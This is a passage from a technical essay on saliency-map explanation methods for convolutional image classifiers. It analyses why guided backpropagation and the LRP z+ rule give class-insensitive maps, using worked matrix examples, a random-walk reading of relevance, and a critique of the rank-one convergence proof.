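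The gap would close if all the $w_m$ were the same vector $\bar w$. Matrices and ReLUs both preserve multiplication by a positive number, so $G(t\bar w) = t\,G(\bar w)$ for any $t > 0$, and the map would be exactly $\big(\sum_m c_{km}\big)\,G(\bar w)$. The evidence for anything close to this is a pair of histograms showing the weights of two fc1 neurons, numbers 26 and 44, which Nie and colleagues picked at random. Both histograms look like narrow Gaussians and nearly coincide. Nie and colleagues conclude from this that the backward maps of any two fc1 neurons are almost the same.

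Histograms of the weights alone don't show whether two neurons' weight vectors point in similar directions, because a histogram records how often each value occurs but not where. For example, the weights (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1) have identical histograms but point in opposite directions. If the weights of two neurons were independent draws centred on zero, their cosine similarity would typically be about 0.006, so the vectors would be nearly perpendicular.

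The conclusion can still hold, because the backward ReLU makes such vectors more alike on the way down. Clip two independent Gaussian vectors with standard deviation $\sigma$ at zero, and their cosine similarity rises from about 0 to

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[[u]^+\big]^2}{\mathbb{E}\big[([u]^+)^2\big]} = \frac{\sigma^2/2\pi}{\sigma^2/2} = \frac{1}{\pi} \approx 0.32 .$$

If the next two layers are wide and have random weights, clipping raises the figure to 0.49 after the first and 0.60 after the second. After thirteen such layers it would be about 0.9. Two classes start closer together than two neurons do, because both classes combine the same rows with nonnegative coefficients. Trained convolutional weights are not random, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism. They show that fc1 neurons can have similar maps without having similar weights, provided the weights have similar statistics.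 The histograms are evidence that the statistics are similar, but they cover only 2 of the 4,096 neurons.

### Tests on trained networks

Nie and colleagues repeated their 10,000-image comparison of the maps for two random logits on the trained VGG-16. As in the random network, the average distance between the two maps was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or the deconvnet. The distance was slightly larger for the deconvnet than for guided backpropagation, which they interpreted as guided backpropagation giving up some class-sensitivity for a cleaner picture.

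A large distance shows only that a map changed. Two maps of pure noise are also far apart, and the gradient scored high even in the random network, where no pixel has any real connection to a class. So the measurement is good evidence against the modified rules but weak evidence for the gradient.

Their next test used an adversarial example, an image changed too slightly for people to see but enough to make the network misclassify it. They altered a photograph of a panda with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classification error. VGG-16 then labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the guided backpropagation and deconvnet maps stayed almost the same. Someone relying on either of these two maps would see nearly the same panda outline as the explanation for both labels.

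The changed gradient map is harder to interpret. Smilkov and colleagues found that gradients can fluctuate widely under imperceptible changes to an image, so some of the change in the panda's map may be unrelated to the new label.

In the most informative experiment, Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into a VGG-16 up to a certain layer and left the weights above it random.

| Trained weights loaded | Guided backpropagation map |
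|---|---|
| First convolutional layer only | Keeps most of the image |
| Up to the first layer of the third block | Loses more patches |
| Up to the first layer of the fifth block | Close to the fully trained map |
| All layers | Background largely gone |

The last two rows differ in five of the sixteen layers: two convolutional layers and all three dense ones. Replacing all five with random weights made almost no visible difference, so the trained convolutional layers do the filtering and the trained dense layers contribute nothing visible. The experiment also bears on the gap in the derivation. When fc1 is random, its neurons' weights are independent and almost perpendicular to each other, yet the map looks almost the same. The maps therefore can't agree because the neurons have nearly identical weights.

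Nie and colleagues also did the reverse, loading all the trained weights except those of a single layer. Randomizing the first convolutional layer made the map blurry. Randomizing the first layer of the third block gave a clean map that showed much of the background, and randomizing the first layer of the fifth block gave a clean map without the background. They conclude that earlier layers matter more. That is probably right, but the test exaggerates the difference. Randomizing an early layer scrambles the input of every trained layer above it, which changes all their masks, while randomizing a late layer leaves the masks below it intact.

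*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, describes guided backpropagation maps as visually largely independent of the model's parameters, and labels this an empirical result rather than a theorem. Based on these results, the description fits the upper layers of VGG-16 but is too strong for the lower ones, since the blurry map shows that the first layer's weights matter a good deal.

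Nie and colleagues compared guided backpropagation maps with the output of an edge detector that subtracts from each pixel its neighbour on the left. On three photographs, the two looked very similar at first glance. The detector marked every horizontal change in brightness, but the trained layers led guided backpropagation to leave out some of the background.

In a trained ResNet-50, the maps again resembled those from VGG-16. They had the same kind of grid-like texture as the maps from the random ResNet-50, so the texture probably comes from the architecture rather than from training. The fc1 argument is hard to apply to ResNet-50, whose only dense layer computes the logits. The similarity between its maps must therefore arise in the convolutional layers, which again suggests that the cause is the backward ReLU rather than anything special about fc1.

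### Masks, switches and the backward ReLU

Two years before this analysis, *Salient deconvolutional networks* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) approached the same question by examining what the backward pass takes from the forward pass. Convolutional and dense layers supply nothing, because the backward pass needs only their weights. A ReLU supplies its mask, and max-pooling supplies its switches. Mahendran and Vedaldi called these records the bottleneck information, because they contain much less information than the activations. Apart from the choice of starting neuron, everything a backward pass reveals about the image has to come through them.

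They then compared eight backward passes on a picture of a trilobite, starting from the most active neuron after the last pooling layer. Each pass sent signals either to the recorded switch positions or to the centre of each pooling window. At the ReLUs, it applied the forward mask, the backward ReLU, both or neither. Applying both, which they named DeSaliNet, is the guided backpropagation rule.

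The backward ReLU was necessary for recovering the edges of the image. The forward masks made the result considerably sharper, while the switches improved it only slightly. Even without switches, the combined rule gave a recognizable picture, arguably crisper than the ordinary deconvnet's. This agrees with the derivation for random networks, where the masks alone are enough for guided backpropagation to recover the image.

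To measure how much information the masks and switches contain about the input image, Mahendran and Vedaldi trained a second network to reconstruct the image from the first network's output, together with the masks, the switches or both. With both, the reconstruction error on validation images was 15% lower than with switches alone and 46% lower than with masks alone. Switches alone gave a 36% lower error than masks alone. So the switches contain more information about the image, although the masks do more to sharpen the picture that a fixed backward rule produces. A trained decoder can learn what a recorded position implies about the image, whereas a fixed backward rule only copies a signal to that position.

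Mahendran and Vedaldi compare the masks and switches to the phase of a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The edges of the image remain if each wave keeps its position but its strength is randomized. Masks and switches likewise record where filters responded and with which sign, but not how strongly. The backward ReLU keeps the returning signal nonnegative, like the forward activations.

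### How much the starting neuron matters

To show what a neuron detects, Zeiler and Fergus found images that excite it strongly and ran the deconvnet on them. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that such an image already contains a lot of information about the neuron, so a picture that merely repeats parts of the image will look specific to the neuron.

They tested this on AlexNet with a photograph of a house. Keeping the masks and switches fixed, they started the backward pass from the most active neuron, then from another neuron chosen at random, and finally from a random positive mixture of all neurons. The pictures barely differed, particularly when the pass started from the logits. The random mixture directly tests the formula above, under which any positive mixture should give the same filtered image.

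Surprisingly, the plain gradient behaved this way too. In VGG-16, however, Nie and colleagues found that gradient maps changed greatly with the class. The two studies used different networks and compared the maps differently. Mahendran and Vedaldi judged by eye where the map was strong, which the masks largely determine. Nie and colleagues also measured distances between maps, which depend on the value at every pixel. Two maps of unit length that are bright in the same places but have unrelated signs there are about $\sqrt{2}$ apart, the same distance as two maps with no bright pixels in common. Both observations could therefore be correct if the class affects the fine pattern of a gradient map more than where the map is strong. Neither study tested this directly.

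The location that a map highlights can be misleading. Maps that start from a neuron after the last pooling layer look concentrated on one part of the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi found a similar concentration when they removed the masks and switches and randomized the filters, leaving only the architecture. When they rescaled the intensities to bring out faint values, the map covered a much larger area than it had seemed to.

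Starting from the logits, they found that the gradient and the combined rule emphasized foreground objects, such as people's faces, while the deconvnet's response was nearly uniform. They concluded that picking out the foreground requires both the ReLU masks and the switches. We would expect this if dead patches disappear from a map only where a mask blocks them.

To measure this, they used the maps to separate objects from their background in 4,276 ImageNet images with hand-marked outlines. They computed each map from the highest logit and passed it to GrabCut, a standard segmentation algorithm. The score is intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true objects divided by the total area they cover together.

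| Map given to GrabCut | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 57.07% | 56.33% |
| Forward mask and backward ReLU (DeSaliNet) | 55.57% | 56.25% |
| Deconvnet | 48.26% | 48.16% |

Using the same Gaussian blob for every image scored 46.27%, so the deconvnet was hardly better than assuming the object is in the middle. An earlier method designed for this benchmark scored 57.3%, but it had far more annotation to learn from. The combined rule's sharper maps gave no advantage over the gradient's fuzzy ones, perhaps because GrabCut leaves holes in an object when only its boundary is marked.

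The benchmark has 445 object categories, and only 215 of them are among the thousand classes the networks had learned. The maps could therefore outline objects for which the network has no logit.

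## Positive relevance rules as a chain of matrices

The z+ rule has a linear backward step, unlike guided backpropagation. For a given image, every layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix that is the same for all classes. The saliency map is therefore exactly the starting relevance multiplied by these matrices, with no averaging over random weights.

### Sharing relevance by positive contributions

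Neuron $i$ of layer $l-1$ contributes $(W_l)_{ji}\,h_{l-1,i}$ to neuron $j$ of layer $l$. The z+ rule drops the negative contributions and divides the relevance of neuron $j$ among the others in proportion to their size:

$$r_{l-1} = Z_l r_l, \qquad (Z_l)_{ij} = \frac{\big[(W_l)_{ji}\,h_{l-1,i}\big]^+}{\sum_m \big[(W_l)_{jm}\,h_{l-1,m}\big]^+}.$$

The backward pass starts from a vector $r_n$ with the logit $f_k(x)$ in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere.

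Take the two-pixel network again, with $x = (2, 1)$. Its first hidden neuron computes $x_1 - x_2$, so it receives contributions of 2 and −1. The rule drops the −1 and gives all of this neuron's relevance to the first pixel. The second hidden neuron computes $x_1 + x_2$ and receives 2 and 1, so its relevance splits into two thirds and one third. The matrix for this layer has one column per hidden neuron:

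$$Z_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2/3 \\ 0 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The logit of class 2 is the second hidden neuron minus the first, −1 + 3 = 2. The rule again drops the −1 and assigns the whole 2 to the second neuron, so $r_1 = (0, 2)$ and $r_0 = (4/3, 2/3)$. The logit equals $(x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_2$, so it doesn't depend on the first pixel. The first pixel still gets most of the relevance because the rule dropped the negative contribution that cancels $x_1$.

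The table compares the z+ rule with gradient × input (each pixel's gradient multiplied by its value) before and after the change to the second row of $W_2$.

| Second row of $W_2$ | Logit | Gradient × input | z+ rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | 2 | (0, 2) | (4/3, 2/3) |
| (1, 1) | 4 | (4, 0) | (3, 1) |

Under gradient × input, all the relevance moves from one pixel to the other. Under the z+ rule, the first pixel's share rises from 67% to 75%. No choice of $W_2$ could bring it below 67%, because the map is always a weighted average of the two columns of $Z_1$.

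### Three methods with one rule

Two research groups developed three methods that share the z+ rule, each with a different aim. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015 to break a classifier's score into pixel contributions that add up to it. Their general rule weights the positive contributions by $\alpha$ and the negative ones by $\beta$, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives the z+ rule. Montavon, Lapuschkin and others from the same group set out to derive such a rule instead of postulating it. Their Deep Taylor Decomposition (2017) uses the z+ rule for every layer that follows a ReLU.

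Zhang and colleagues designed excitation backpropagation as a model of top-down attention, meant to find the part of a picture that belongs to a given class. In their model, the inputs of each neuron compete, and each wins with a probability proportional to its positive contribution.

Preprocessing usually makes some pixels negative, so Deep Taylor Decomposition has two further rules for the first layer. One shares relevance in proportion to the squared weights. The other applies when every pixel has a known lower and upper limit. It multiplies each positive weight by the pixel value minus the lower limit, and each negative weight by the pixel value minus the upper limit, so no product is negative. Sixt and colleagues point out that both rules keep the matrix nonnegative.

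### A random walk from the class to the pixels

Chaining the layers gives

$$r_0 = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, r_n .$$

Every entry of these matrices is nonnegative, and every column sums to one, because the denominator is the sum of the numerators. The column sums make the total relevance the same at every layer:

$$\sum_i r_{l-1,i} = \sum_j \Big(\sum_i (Z_l)_{ij}\Big) r_{l,j} = \sum_j r_{l,j} = f_k(x).$$

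The literature calls this relevance conservation. Because of the same two properties, column $j$ of $Z_l$ can be read as a list of probabilities. These probabilities define a random walk that starts at the logit of class $k$ and moves down one layer at a time, choosing among a neuron's inputs with the probabilities in its column. A neuron's relevance is the logit multiplied by the probability that the walk passes through it, and a pixel's relevance is the logit multiplied by the probability that the walk ends there. The matrix product sums over all routes to a pixel.

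In VGG-16 the walk takes 21 steps, 16 through layers with weights and 5 through max-pooling layers, where it always moves to the winning position. Walks from two different classes have different probabilities only at the first step, and after that they use the same matrix columns.

In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) use these routes to find which hidden units connect a class to a region of the picture. They analyzed 200 photographs of cats and dogs that VGG-16 recognized as such. The animal's head covered 21% of the median picture but received 51% of the pixel relevance. Half of the relevance that ended in the head had passed through 24 of the 512 channels of the last convolutional layer.

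Since the matrices have no negative entries, every pixel's relevance has the same sign as the logit. If new random weights in the last layer change the logit's sign, the whole map changes sign too. Sixt and colleagues saw this happen with LRP and Deep Taylor Decomposition, and compared the original map with both the new map and its negative.

### Which weights enter which matrix

The later weights enter the product much as they do for the gradient. Replacing $W_j$ changes $Z_j$ and, through the activations, the matrices above it, but leaves $Z_1, \dots, Z_{j-1}$ unchanged. Once top-down randomization reaches layer $j$, the new map is the old product $Z_1 \cdots Z_{j-1}$ applied to a new vector $r_{j-1}$.

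This pattern therefore can't explain why only the z+ map stays the same. The difference shows up if we write the relevance of each neuron as its activation times a factor, $r_{l,j} = h_{l,j}\,c_{l,j}$. When activations and pixels are nonnegative, the z+ rule becomes

$$c_{l-1} = (W_l^+)^T S_l\, c_l ,$$

where $W_l^+$ is $W_l$ with its negative entries set to zero. The diagonal matrix $S_l$ holds each neuron's activation divided by the sum of its positive contributions. This has the form of the gradient's rule, $W_l^T M_l$, with two changes. The negative weights are gone, and a number between 0 and 1 replaces the on-off mask. Gibaru and Nyiri describe this number as the share of a neuron's excitation that survives the inhibition. It is 1/2 for the first hidden neuron of the two-pixel network and 1 for the second. An inactive neuron has a value of 0, so the z+ rule needs no separate forward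 mask.

A hidden layer's negative weights still affect its activations, and so the matrices above it. The last layer has no matrix above it, so its negative weights can change only the size and sign of the logit. Normalization removes the size, so two classes with the same positive weights and entirely different negative ones get the same map, up to its sign.

### Biases and neurons with no positive input

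When the bias is folded into $W_l$ as an extra input, a positive bias absorbs part of the relevance, and a walk that reaches it ends there. Gibaru and Nyiri measured this share for VGG-16 on 200 photographs and found that the biases absorbed on average 16% of the logit under the z+ rule and 92% under gradient × input. The relevance of the pixels therefore adds up to the logit only if the relevance of the biases is included.

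The alternative is to keep the biases in the forward pass and set them to zero in the backward pass, as in the experiments in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025). The biases then receive no relevance. But a neuron that is active only because of its bias has no positive contributions left to receive its relevance, so that relevance is lost.

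With the biases included, a hidden ReLU neuron that receives no positive contribution is inactive and has no relevance to pass on, so the formula's division of zero by zero doesn't matter. A logit that receives no positive contribution is an exception, because the walk can't start from it.

Networks whose hidden values can be negative lose relevance more often. ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, has no ReLU after the additions in its residual connections. When both added numbers are negative, the z+ rule can't pass relevance back to either of them. In Gibaru and Nyiri's tests, the lost relevance amounted to 45% of the logit for the median photograph.

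*Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (Otsuki, Iida and colleagues, 2024) splits the relevance at each such addition in proportion to the absolute values of the two numbers. This conserves relevance and keeps the matrices nonnegative, but it also gives positive relevance to a branch that lowered the sum. Within that branch, the z+ rule then assigns the relevance to the inputs that made the branch's output less negative.

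### The Deep Taylor derivation

Deep Taylor Decomposition treats the relevance of neuron $j$ as a function of the activations one layer below. It looks for a root point, a set of activations at which this function is zero, and takes a first-order Taylor expansion there. Each input contributes one term, the slope times the difference between the input's actual value and its value at the root. These terms become the relevances of the inputs, so the explanation depends on the choice of root.

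To obtain the slope, the derivation assumes that $r_{l,j} = c_{l,j}\,h_{l,j}$ with a constant $c_{l,j}$. The relevance is then zero where the neuron switches off. Montavon and colleagues reach such a point by shrinking every input that has a positive weight by the same fraction $t$ and leaving the others alone. Without a bias, the neuron switches off when

$$t = \frac{h_{l,j}}{\sum_m \big[(W_l)_{jm}\,h_{l-1,m}\big]^+},$$

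and the term for input $i$ is

$$c_{l,j}\,(W_l)^+_{ji}\,t\,h_{l-1,i} = (Z_l)_{ij}\,r_{l,j},$$

which is the z+ rule. For the first hidden neuron of the two-pixel network, the root is (1, 1): the first pixel shrinks from 2 to 1 and the second stays where it is. All the relevance therefore goes to the first pixel. The derivation requires biases that are zero or negative, since a positive one could push $t$ above 1 and make the root's activations negative.

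The derivation's weak point is that it treats $c_{l,j}$ as a constant, although by the recursion above it depends on the activations through $S_{l+1}$ and the matrices above it. The argument for ignoring this dependence is that $c_{l,j}$ sums over many neurons, so a single activation changes it little. This approximation fails in the two-pixel network. For class 2, the relevance of the second hidden neuron is its activation minus that of the first neuron, which is $2x_2$. The derivation replaces this with two thirds of the neuron's own activation, $\tfrac{2}{3}(x_1 + x_2)$. Both functions equal 2 at this image, but expanding the correct one would give all the relevance to the second pixel, as gradient × input does. Expanding the replacement, which loses the last layer's negative weight, gives (4/3, 2/3).

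The first result in Sixt and Landgraf's *A Rigorous Study of the Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) is that Deep Taylor Decomposition reduces to gradient × input if the roots stay fixed when the input moves slightly. In the simplest version, each layer has one fixed root $\tilde h_l$. At the top, neuron $i$ gets the relevance $(W_n)_{ki}(h_{n-1,i} - \tilde h_{n-1,i})$. Differentiating this with respect to the layer below removes the fixed root and leaves the ordinary derivative of the logit. The same happens at every further layer, so the pixels get the gradient times the difference between the image and its root. With a root at zero, this is gradient × input.

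If the roots move with the input, their movement adds to the slopes at the next layer down. The theory doesn't prescribe how they move, so Sixt and Landgraf could show that a suitable choice of movement justifies any explanation. The z+ roots do move with the input. For class 2, the root of the logit lies at the activations (1, 1), and its second coordinate always equals the activation of the first neuron.

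They also found in experiments that the roots didn't lie in the same linear region as the input. Some neurons therefore switch on or off between the root and the input, and a first-order expansion of the network is no longer exact. They warned against citing the theory as a reason to trust the explanations. Given their result, the z+ rule can still be used as a heuristic, but Taylor's theorem doesn't justify it.

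### Weight-free bounds

Binder and colleagues study LRP as a product of matrices whose columns sum to one. For the z+ rule with a starting relevance of 1, they prove that every value in the map lies between 0 and 1, whatever the weights. This follows from the random walk, since the values are probabilities. The corresponding bound for the gradient contains the product of the norms of all the weight matrices, which can be very large.

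They wanted the bound for averages of maps over many altered copies of one image, such as copies with different brightness. The "convergence" in their title refers to such an average approaching its expected value, not to a matrix product approaching rank one. They tested convergence on 1,000 ImageNet images by comparing two averages from separate sets of copies. In ResNet-50, the median distance between the averages was 447 to 1,796 times as large for the squared gradient as for the z+ rule. After they scaled all averages to length one, the ratio was only 2.1 to 3.1, so most of the gap came from the scale of the maps.

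The weight-free bound limits how large a map can get, while the randomization test measures whether the map's pattern changes. The maps (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, both satisfy the bound but don't overlap. The bound is therefore not enough to explain why LRP reacts so little to top-down randomization, contrary to what Binder and colleagues claim.

They also analyse singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along certain perpendicular directions. These could be relevant because a matrix is close to rank one when its largest singular value is far above the others. But their results only bound the size of the singular values. Their claim that a layer with $S$ inputs and $R$ outputs always has a singular value of $\sqrt{R/S}$ is too strong. For $Z_1$ above, that value would be 1, but the singular values are about 1.22 and 0.27. Their proof only shows that the largest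 is at least $\sqrt{R/S}$. The bound on map values has a separate proof and isn't affected.

### Relevance as optimal transport

Gibaru and Nyiri describe relevance as a flow along the network's connections. The flow that enters a hidden neuron from above must equal the flow that leaves it below, and the total must equal the logit. Many flows satisfy these conditions. Gibaru and Nyiri choose the one whose proportions at each neuron are closest to those of a reference, such as the forward contributions. They measure closeness by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and prove that there is always exactly one closest flow. If the reference consists of the positive contributions, the z+ rule produces this flow. If the reference consists of all contributions with their signs, and the network has only ReLU and max-pooling nodes, gradient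 × input produces it.

The entropy of the best flow is always zero, so the flow matches the reference's proportions exactly. The theorem therefore restates each rule as a choice of reference. Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that it doesn't determine which reference to use or guarantee a faithful explanation. Because it covers both gradient × input and the z+ rule, it doesn't explain why only one of them ignores the later layers.

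Their results on continuity do distinguish the two rules. When a tiny change in the image switches a hidden neuron on, the gradient × input map jumps, while the z+ map generally changes smoothly. When they added noise with a standard deviation of $10^{-5}$ to 40 photographs, the median change in the map was 1.5% for gradient × input and 0.06% for the z+ rule. This stability is useful if it reflects the network, but a map that ignored the network entirely would be even more stable.

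On 50 photographs, they also compared the maps for the two classes that VGG-16 ranked highest. The rank correlation between the pixels of the two maps was 1.00 for the z+ rule and 0.76 for gradient × input. A new rule that they derived by comparing flows connection by connection, with positive contributions as the reference, also reached 1.00. The z+ rule still did far better than gradient × input (0.431 against 0.053) on their faithfulness test, which blurs patches of the image in order of relevance and tracks the logit. They note that the test rewards maps that cover the object, even if those maps don't distinguish one class from another.

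Gibaru and Nyiri attribute the identical rankings to the class entering only through the output layer. But the class enters the gradient in the same place, so the difference between the two methods must arise further down. In terms of the walk, the maps for two classes can agree only if the steps after the first remove the effect of where the walk began. Conservation and nonnegative entries don't guarantee this. If every neuron passed all its relevance to a different neuron below, both properties would hold, but where the walk ended would still depend on where it began. For that dependence to disappear, the columns of the matrices must overlap, as the two columns of $Z_1$ do at the first pixel.

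## Why a chain of nonnegative matrices tends to rank one

Suppose that every layer of a small network passes relevance down through the same matrix,

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.3 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A walk moves to the first neuron in the layer below with probability 0.8 from the first neuron and 0.3 from the second. Class A starts with all its relevance at the first neuron and class B with all of it at the second, so their relevance does not overlap at the top.

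| Layers passed | Relevance of class A | Relevance of class B | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 90° |
| 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.7) | 52.8° |
| 2 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.45, 0.55) | 27.5° |
| 3 | (0.65, 0.35) | (0.525, 0.475) | 13.8° |
| 10 | (0.6004, 0.3996) | (0.5994, 0.4006) | 0.1° |

The difference between the two starts is (1, −1), and $Z$ turns it into (0.5, −0.5). The difference halves at each layer, so 1/1024 of it is left after ten layers. Both classes end up close to (0.6, 0.4), the vector that $Z$ leaves unchanged. A screen with 256 brightness levels can't show a difference of 0.001, so the maps for the two classes look the same.

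The effect doesn't depend on repeating the same matrix, and the matrices of real layers all differ. Put the matrix $Z_1$ of the two-pixel network, with columns (1, 0) and (2/3, 1/3), at the bottom of the chain. The first pixel then gets between 67% and 100% of the relevance, whatever arrives from above. With one copy of $Z$ on top of $Z_1$, the range is 77% to 93%. With two copies it is 82% to 90%, and with three it is 84% to 88%. Each range lies inside the one before. If more layers are added on top, trained or random, the first pixel's share stays inside the last range, which is set by the layers at the bottom. This is the situation in top-down randomization, which replaces the upper matrices and keeps the lower ones.

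### The theorem and its shrinking cone

Sixt and colleagues turned this into a general theorem. Take a sequence of matrices $Z_1, Z_2, Z_3, \dots$ without negative entries, and suppose that the matrices approach a limit. Exclude two cases: a column of the limit is zero, or two columns of the limit are orthogonal. Then the product approaches a rank-one matrix,

$$Z_1 Z_2 Z_3 \cdots = c\,\gamma^T .$$

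The vector $c$ has one entry per pixel, and $\gamma$ has one entry per starting neuron. Multiplying the matrix $c\gamma^T$ by a starting relevance $r$ gives $c\,(\gamma^T r)$. Since $\gamma^T r$ is a single number, every starting relevance gives the same picture $c$ at a different strength.

Two vectors without negative entries are orthogonal only if no position is positive in both. If two columns are orthogonal, their neurons therefore pass relevance to entirely different neurons below. Unless something mixes it, this relevance can stay separate however long the chain is, so the theorem has to exclude orthogonal columns.

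Sixt and colleagues last revised their paper in February 2024. Its abstract is identical to that of the 2020 conference version, so the revision withdrew none of the main claims.

The theorem can be pictured as a narrowing cone. The nonnegative combinations of a matrix's columns form a cone, which in two dimensions is the wedge between the two columns. Multiplying on the right by another nonnegative matrix replaces the columns with nonnegative combinations of them, so the new columns lie inside the old cone. In the table, the wedge narrows from 53° to 27° to 14°. Adding layers at the top of the network adds matrices on the right, so each added layer narrows the cone formed by the layers below it. If the cone closes to a single ray, that ray is $c$.

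But nested cones don't have to shrink to a single ray. Multiplying by the identity matrix, for example, leaves a cone unchanged. The proof therefore tracks the smallest cosine between any two columns to show that the cone keeps narrowing.

### The proof

Let $C_l = Z_1 \cdots Z_l$, let $v_1, v_2, \dots$ be its columns scaled to length one, and let $s$ be the smallest cosine between any two of them. Multiplying by $Z_{l+1}$ gives new columns that are mixtures of the old ones. Take two of them, $u = \sum_i a_i v_i$ and $w = \sum_j b_j v_j$, where no coefficient is negative. Their inner product is

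$$u^T w = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, v_i^T v_j \;\ge\; s \sum_i a_i \sum_j b_j ,$$

because every $v_i^T v_j$ is at least $s$. A mixture of unit vectors is no longer than the sum of its coefficients, so $\|u\| \le \sum_i a_i$ and $\|w\| \le \sum_j b_j$. Dividing the inner product by the two lengths shows that the cosine between $u$ and $w$ is at least $s$. The smallest cosine therefore never falls from one layer to the next. It can't exceed one either, so it has to settle at some value.

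Could it settle below one? The terms with $i = j$ rule this out unless the two mixtures have no ingredient in common, because $v_i^T v_i$ equals one rather than $s$. Keeping these terms sharpens the bound to

$$\cos(u, w) \;\ge\; s + (1 - s)\,\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sum_i a_i \sum_j b_j} .$$

The fraction on the right is the least that each layer closes of the remaining gap to one. If that fraction stays above a fixed positive number, the gap goes to zero and all the columns end up pointing the same way. The fraction is zero only if $a_i b_i = 0$ for every $i$, which means the two columns of $Z_{l+1}$ that supplied the coefficients are orthogonal. The theorem excludes orthogonal columns in the limit. It also excludes a zero column, because a zero vector has no direction.

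The argument has a gap at the point where the columns are scaled to length one. The coefficient $a_i$ is an entry of $Z_{l+1}$ multiplied by the length of column $i$ of $C_l$. If some columns grow much faster than others, an ingredient that two mixtures share can fade away, even though $Z_{l+1}$ never changes. This happens with the constant matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

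No column of $A$ is zero and no two are orthogonal, so $A$ meets the theorem's conditions. But the smallest cosine between columns is 0.20 for $A$, 0.36 for $A^2$ and 0.43 for $A^3$, and it tends to 0.5 rather than to one. Each further multiplication by $A$ adds the first column to both the second and the third, and they share nothing else. The first column always has length one, while the other two roughly double in length at every step, so adding it changes the angle between them less and less.

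The last lines of the proof also exclude a column with a single nonzero entry, a condition missing from the theorem's statement. This condition would rule out $A$, whose first column is (1, 0, 0), but it isn't enough to guarantee convergence to rank one. Splitting the first neuron of $A$ into two identical ones, each with half of the original entry of 1, removes that column and leaves a chain whose smallest cosine tends to 1/3.

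For the z+ rule, the gap doesn't matter, because all columns of its matrices sum to one, and so do all columns of their products. A nonnegative vector of $m$ entries that sum to one has a Euclidean length between $1/\sqrt m$ and 1, so no column can become more than $\sqrt m$ times as long as another. If we rescale the columns of $A$ to sum to one, the chain converges. The first neuron then keeps all the relevance it gets, and the other two pass a third of theirs to it at every step, so in the limit it holds all the relevance.

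### What remains of the class

Equal column sums also determine $\gamma$. If we scale $c$ so that its entries sum to one, every column of the limit must be exactly $c$, and every entry of $\gamma$ is 1. The only nonzero entry of the starting vector is the logit $f_k(x)$, so

$$r_0 = c\,(\gamma^T r_n) = f_k(x)\, c .$$

The map is the class's logit times an image that is the same for every class. Maps for two classes with logits of 12 and 3 therefore differ only by a factor of four, which normalization removes.

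Normalization doesn't remove the multiplier's sign, however. Randomizing the last layer changes only the multiplier, and with weights centred on zero the new logit is negative in about half of all draws, so the sign of the whole map can flip. The flip contains only one bit of information about the new weights, even though it may look like a strong reaction to the randomization.

The picture $c$, which shows where a walk ends up regardless of where it began, does depend on the image and the trained weights. Randomizing the lower layers therefore changes it. The change should be gradual as randomization moves down the network, because fewer of the original matrices remain to narrow the cone. In the example with $Z_1$ at the bottom, the first pixel's share can change by 4 percentage points if three copies of $Z$ remain, by 17 if one remains, and by 33 if only $Z_1$ does.

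### Two walks that meet

The theorem describes a limit, which no real network reaches. Because the columns of the z+ matrices sum to one, there is also a bound that holds for any number of layers. Define the overlap of layer $l$ as

$$\omega_l = \min_{j,k} \sum_i \min\big\{ (Z_l)_{ij},\, (Z_l)_{ik} \big\},$$

where $j$ and $k$ run over the active neurons. It is the amount of probability that any two columns have in common, at the least. For the matrix $Z$ above it is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

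Now take two walks, one for each class, that stand at neurons $j$ and $k$. We can choose their next steps together, so that with probability at least $\omega_l$ both go to the same neuron, without changing either walk's own probabilities. From there they can stay together, because both now use the same column. The probability that they are still apart at the pixels is at most

$$(1 - \omega_1)(1 - \omega_2) \cdots (1 - \omega_n),$$

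and this number bounds the difference between the two normalized maps, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences between their pixels. In the worked case, the bound is $0.5^{10}$, which is exactly the difference that remained.

This version doesn't require taking a limit, and the matrices can have different sizes, as they do in any real network. It also allows columns with a single nonzero entry. Every column of a max-pooling layer's matrix has this form, with a 1 at the recorded position. The matrix's overlap is zero, so it leaves the bound unchanged.

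John Hajnal used such overlaps in the 1950s, long before saliency maps, to study random walks whose probabilities change at every step. In 1976 he studied when products of general nonnegative matrices approach rank one. Shmuel Friedland proved a related theorem in 2006 for square matrices that approach a limit. The limit may have negative entries but must have a single dominant eigenvalue. This condition excludes the matrix $A$ above, whose eigenvalues are 1, 2 and −2. Because 2 and −2 have the same magnitude, neither dominates, and the columns never converge to one direction.

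### Birkhoff's contraction

There is another classical way to see the cone close, due to Garrett Birkhoff in 1957. It uses a distance between directions, the Hilbert distance, which for two vectors with positive entries is

$$d(x, y) = \log \max_{i,j} \frac{x_i\, y_j}{x_j\, y_i} .$$

Multiplying $x$ or $y$ by a positive number doesn't change this distance, so it compares maps as a viewer does, after normalization. Birkhoff showed that a matrix with only positive entries shrinks every such distance by at least a fixed factor. Kritchevski (2025), in *Alignment in products of positive matrices and Birkhoff's contraction formula*, gives the best possible factor as

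$$\tau(A) = 1 - \frac{2}{1 + \sqrt{R(A)}} .$$

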